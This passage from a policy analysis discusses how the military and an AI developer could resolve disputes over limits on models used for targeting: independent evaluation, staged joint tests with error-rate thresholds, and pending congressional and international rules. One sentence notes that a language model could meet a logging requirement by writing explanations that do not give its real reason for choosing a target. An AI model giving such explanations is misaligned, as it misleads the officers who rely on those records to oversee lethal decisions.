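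An evaluator also adds a place where secrets can leak. An enemy who obtained the jamming results would learn which jammer to build, and the developer would worry about its model's weights leaking. Both risks are smaller if the evaluator works inside a government facility and takes away only its report. But security clearances can take months, so the department would have to choose its evaluators before it needed them.

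### Joint tests that lift a limit in stages

Under joint testing, the developer and the military would agree in advance on what the model must achieve, test it together, and relax the developer's limit each time the model passed. Anthropic offered joint research, but without a pass mark the department could not tell whether good results would lead Anthropic to relax its limits.

For the jamming example, the schedule might look like this:

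| Stage | What the model may do with jammed footage | Error rate needed to move up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run in the background, with nobody acting on its answers | Below 5% |
| 2 | Give a second opinion after an analyst has identified the vehicle | Below 1% |
| 3 | Propose targets, which an officer checks against another source | Below 0.1%, including with newly found jammers |
| 4 | Propose targets under the same rules as in clear conditions | |

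The department should set the acceptable error rates, because it is accountable for the harm caused by the model's mistakes and by going without the model. The developer should help choose the tests, because it knows where the model is likely to fail. If the developer thinks the department's rates are too high, it can decline the contract before anyone depends on the model. After it signs, the limit ends automatically when the model passes the tests, and the developer cannot add new conditions.

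The two sides also have to agree on how many mistakes the model may make in a test. To show an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence, testers could require about 300 independent images without a mistake. But a model with a true error rate of 0.5%, twice as good as required, would pass with a probability of only

(1 − 0.005)³⁰⁰ ≈ 22%

A larger test is fairer. If the testers use 1,700 images and allow up to 10 mistakes, the same model passes about 76% of the time. A model that gets 1% wrong still has only about a 5% chance of passing either test. The department would probably prefer the larger test if it wants to use a good model, and the developer would have no reliability reason to oppose it.

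Repeated attempts can undermine the result. If a model with a 1% error rate has a 5% chance of passing each time, its chance of passing at least once in ten attempts is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

The agreement would therefore have to count every attempt, or require stronger evidence after a failure. Otherwise an impatient department could repeat the test until the model passed by chance. The developer could do the same, since it earns more once the limit is lifted.

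Either side could also obstruct the tests. A developer that opposed autonomous weapons on moral grounds might keep finding reasons to postpone testing, and a department that wanted no limits might refuse to provide footage and then complain that the limit was still in place. The contract could discourage both by ending the limit if the developer missed an agreed test date and keeping it if the department withheld the footage. A senior official could override a stage in an emergency, but would have to sign for it and tell the developer afterwards.

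The department already has some of the means to do this. The 2026 act ordered a task force on AI "sandboxes", isolated systems where staff can try out models without affecting operations. Basumallik and colleagues note that Congress gave at least as much attention to training staff as to developing and testing AI tools, and that the act does not directly address how to move a successful experiment into real operations. A staged agreement would fill that gap for the models it covered.

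Staged testing can resolve only disputes about reliability. If the model passed but Anthropic kept its limit because Amodei worried about one person controlling an army of drones, the department could fairly say that the tests were irrelevant. Before testing began, the company would have to state which of its objections the tests could remove.

### Comparing the four

| | Duty to warn | Certification | Independent evaluation | Joint testing |
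|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | A day to send the warning | Weeks or months, with a temporary limit from the first day | Weeks if the evaluator already has clearance | Months, with some use allowed along the way |
| Who learns of the weakness | The developer and the department | The same, plus the technical authority | The same two, plus an outside body | The developer's test team and the department |
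| Independence | Low, since the developer reports and the user decides | Moderate, if the authority does not answer to the programme | High, if its funding is secure | Low, though each side can check the other |
| Who bears the blame for a wrong strike | The department, unless the developer hid something | The authority, or whoever exceeded its limit | The department, which has the evaluator's figures | Both, for the tests they agreed on |

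The department could combine these approaches. The warning could lead to a temporary restriction, the evaluator could measure the error rate for each jammer, and joint tests could show when to lift the restriction. For an office assistant, a duty to warn is probably enough. The other three approaches cost too much to use on every model, so the department should keep them for uses where a mistake could kill someone.

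Shared blame is a drawback of joint testing. After a wrong strike, the developer might say the footage was unrepresentative, and the department might say the model was faulty. A written record of who supplied each part of the evidence would help an investigator, but it would not replace a named official who accepted the risk.

### Rules from Congress

All four arrangements require the department's agreement, and a later secretary could abandon them. Congress could require them. It could also set limits that apply to every supplier, so that no developer loses business to a rival by insisting on one.

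So far, Congress has mostly required information. The department must brief it within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09, report annually until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and notify it within 30 days of waiving the directive. The notice must be unclassified and give reasons, but it can have a classified annex. Basumallik and colleagues found a gap in these rules, because the department need not tell Congress when it extends a waiver beyond the expected period.

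In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee went further. Its draft defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2027 would forbid using AI to apply lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment", to launch nuclear weapons, or to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) connects the draft to the Anthropic dispute, and the draft covers both subjects on which Anthropic had kept limits.

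The weapons rule is looser than Anthropic's limit. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee largely endorsed the department's use of lethal autonomous weapons and wanted it to "maximize uses" of the technology. But the draft also makes the vague phrase about human judgement more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and stop it, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. A language model could appear to meet the last requirement by writing an explanation for every target, though the explanation might not give the real reason for its choice.

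The draft would also write the directive's review process into law and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository could be the most useful part for judging reliability. If ten commands each saw the model misidentify two vehicles under jamming, each might miss a pattern that someone reading all 20 reports would notice. Developers would benefit only if the department let them see the entries about their own models.

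The draft would require DOT&E to ensure that weapons work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt, which would clearly cover jamming. But the department wants to cut DOT&E's budget by two-thirds.

The House was more permissive. Its bill would give the department a year to update its policy with procedures for identifying the commanders responsible for authorising, supervising and stopping the use of force. The requirement covers "artificial intelligence-enabled systems" as well as autonomous ones, so it might apply to decision support. The House Armed Services Committee's one-page summary, *FY27 NDAA*, says the bill will accelerate autonomous systems and mentions no limits on them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, complained that the House had failed to strengthen human oversight.

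Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would set design and safety requirements that also cover semi-autonomous weapons, which the department exempts from senior review. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed banning AI from the targeting as well as the launch of nuclear weapons, but the committee did not adopt her proposal.

The committee approved its bill by 18 votes to 9 (Inside Unmanned Systems, *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*). On 14 July the full Senate voted 50 to 46 to take up the bill, short of the 60 votes needed (LegiScan, *US SB4784*, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but the Senate still had only the committee's (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). A week later the Center for American Progress was still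 urging Congress to put safeguards in the final act (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*).

The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a new text dated 8 December, refers to a joint explanatory statement, which normally accompanies a bill that the two chambers have negotiated. Its sections on testing cover deputy directors for DOT&E, regional test hubs and an alternative testing route for some programmes. It was still a bill on that date, so neither the Senate committee's limits nor the House's were law. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire.

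The executive branch moved faster than Congress on suppliers' restrictions, issuing a memorandum in June. In September, according to Constantin, Michael said the department needed to use software "for all lawful purposes, in an unconstrained way". Michael suggested the free market and conversations with industry could deal with any harms. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) shows that the Senate committee's bill has sections on information about supply chain risk and on competition in AI procurement, which could further weaken each supplier's limits.

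The main argument for leaving the rules to Congress is that neither Anthropic nor the department has a good claim to set them alone. Anthropic has no mandate from voters, and the department would be setting limits on itself. Members of Congress can hear from both in closed sessions, and voters can remove them. A statute would also outlast a change of secretary or chief executive. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, 75% of Americans think decisions about lethal force should involve meaningful human judgement. But the alternative in its poll question was leaving those decisions "entirely to AI systems", which hardly anyone proposes, so the result is little help in deciding where the limits should be.

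Congress is badly placed to set the maximum error rate for a particular model facing a particular jammer. A figure written into law in 2026 could be dangerous or needlessly strict by 2028. Basumallik and colleagues suggest putting all or part of Directive 3000.09 into law, perhaps keeping the department's power to waive it, and having detailed rules expire after one or two years so that Congress has to review them. Expiry dates seem sensible for technical requirements, but an expiry date on the basic duties to test, record failures and name the person who accepts a risk would mostly let the department wait for those duties to lapse.

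A statute could require the department to set a maximum error rate for each lethal use, have the model independently tested against that limit, and report the result to the defence committees in secret. Congress would decide the procedure, the department would decide how much risk to accept, and the developer would be legally required to share what it knows. A developer that still objected could decline the work.

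### International rules

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty on conventional weapons. A group of experts had a mandate to draft elements of a possible agreement in time for the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The talks work by consensus, so a single military power can block a binding rule. Much of the drafting has followed a two-part approach that would ban weapons nobody can use lawfully and regulate the others.

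Such an agreement could require human control and limit where and for how long a weapon operates. It would probably not affect the command in the jamming example, because an officer approves each target. Inspectors would also find it hard to enforce. They can count missiles, but a drone that waits for an officer's approval may look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update can turn one into the other.

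The EU's AI Act leaves AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes to national governments. A developer that sells the same general-purpose model to hospitals and armies still has to follow the Act for its civilian business, which includes documenting how it trained and tested the model. A European defence ministry could ask for the same documents in its contract, and they might show, for example, that the developer had never tested the model on degraded video. But no EU regulator would require the developer to run that test for the army, so the ministry would have to ask for it.
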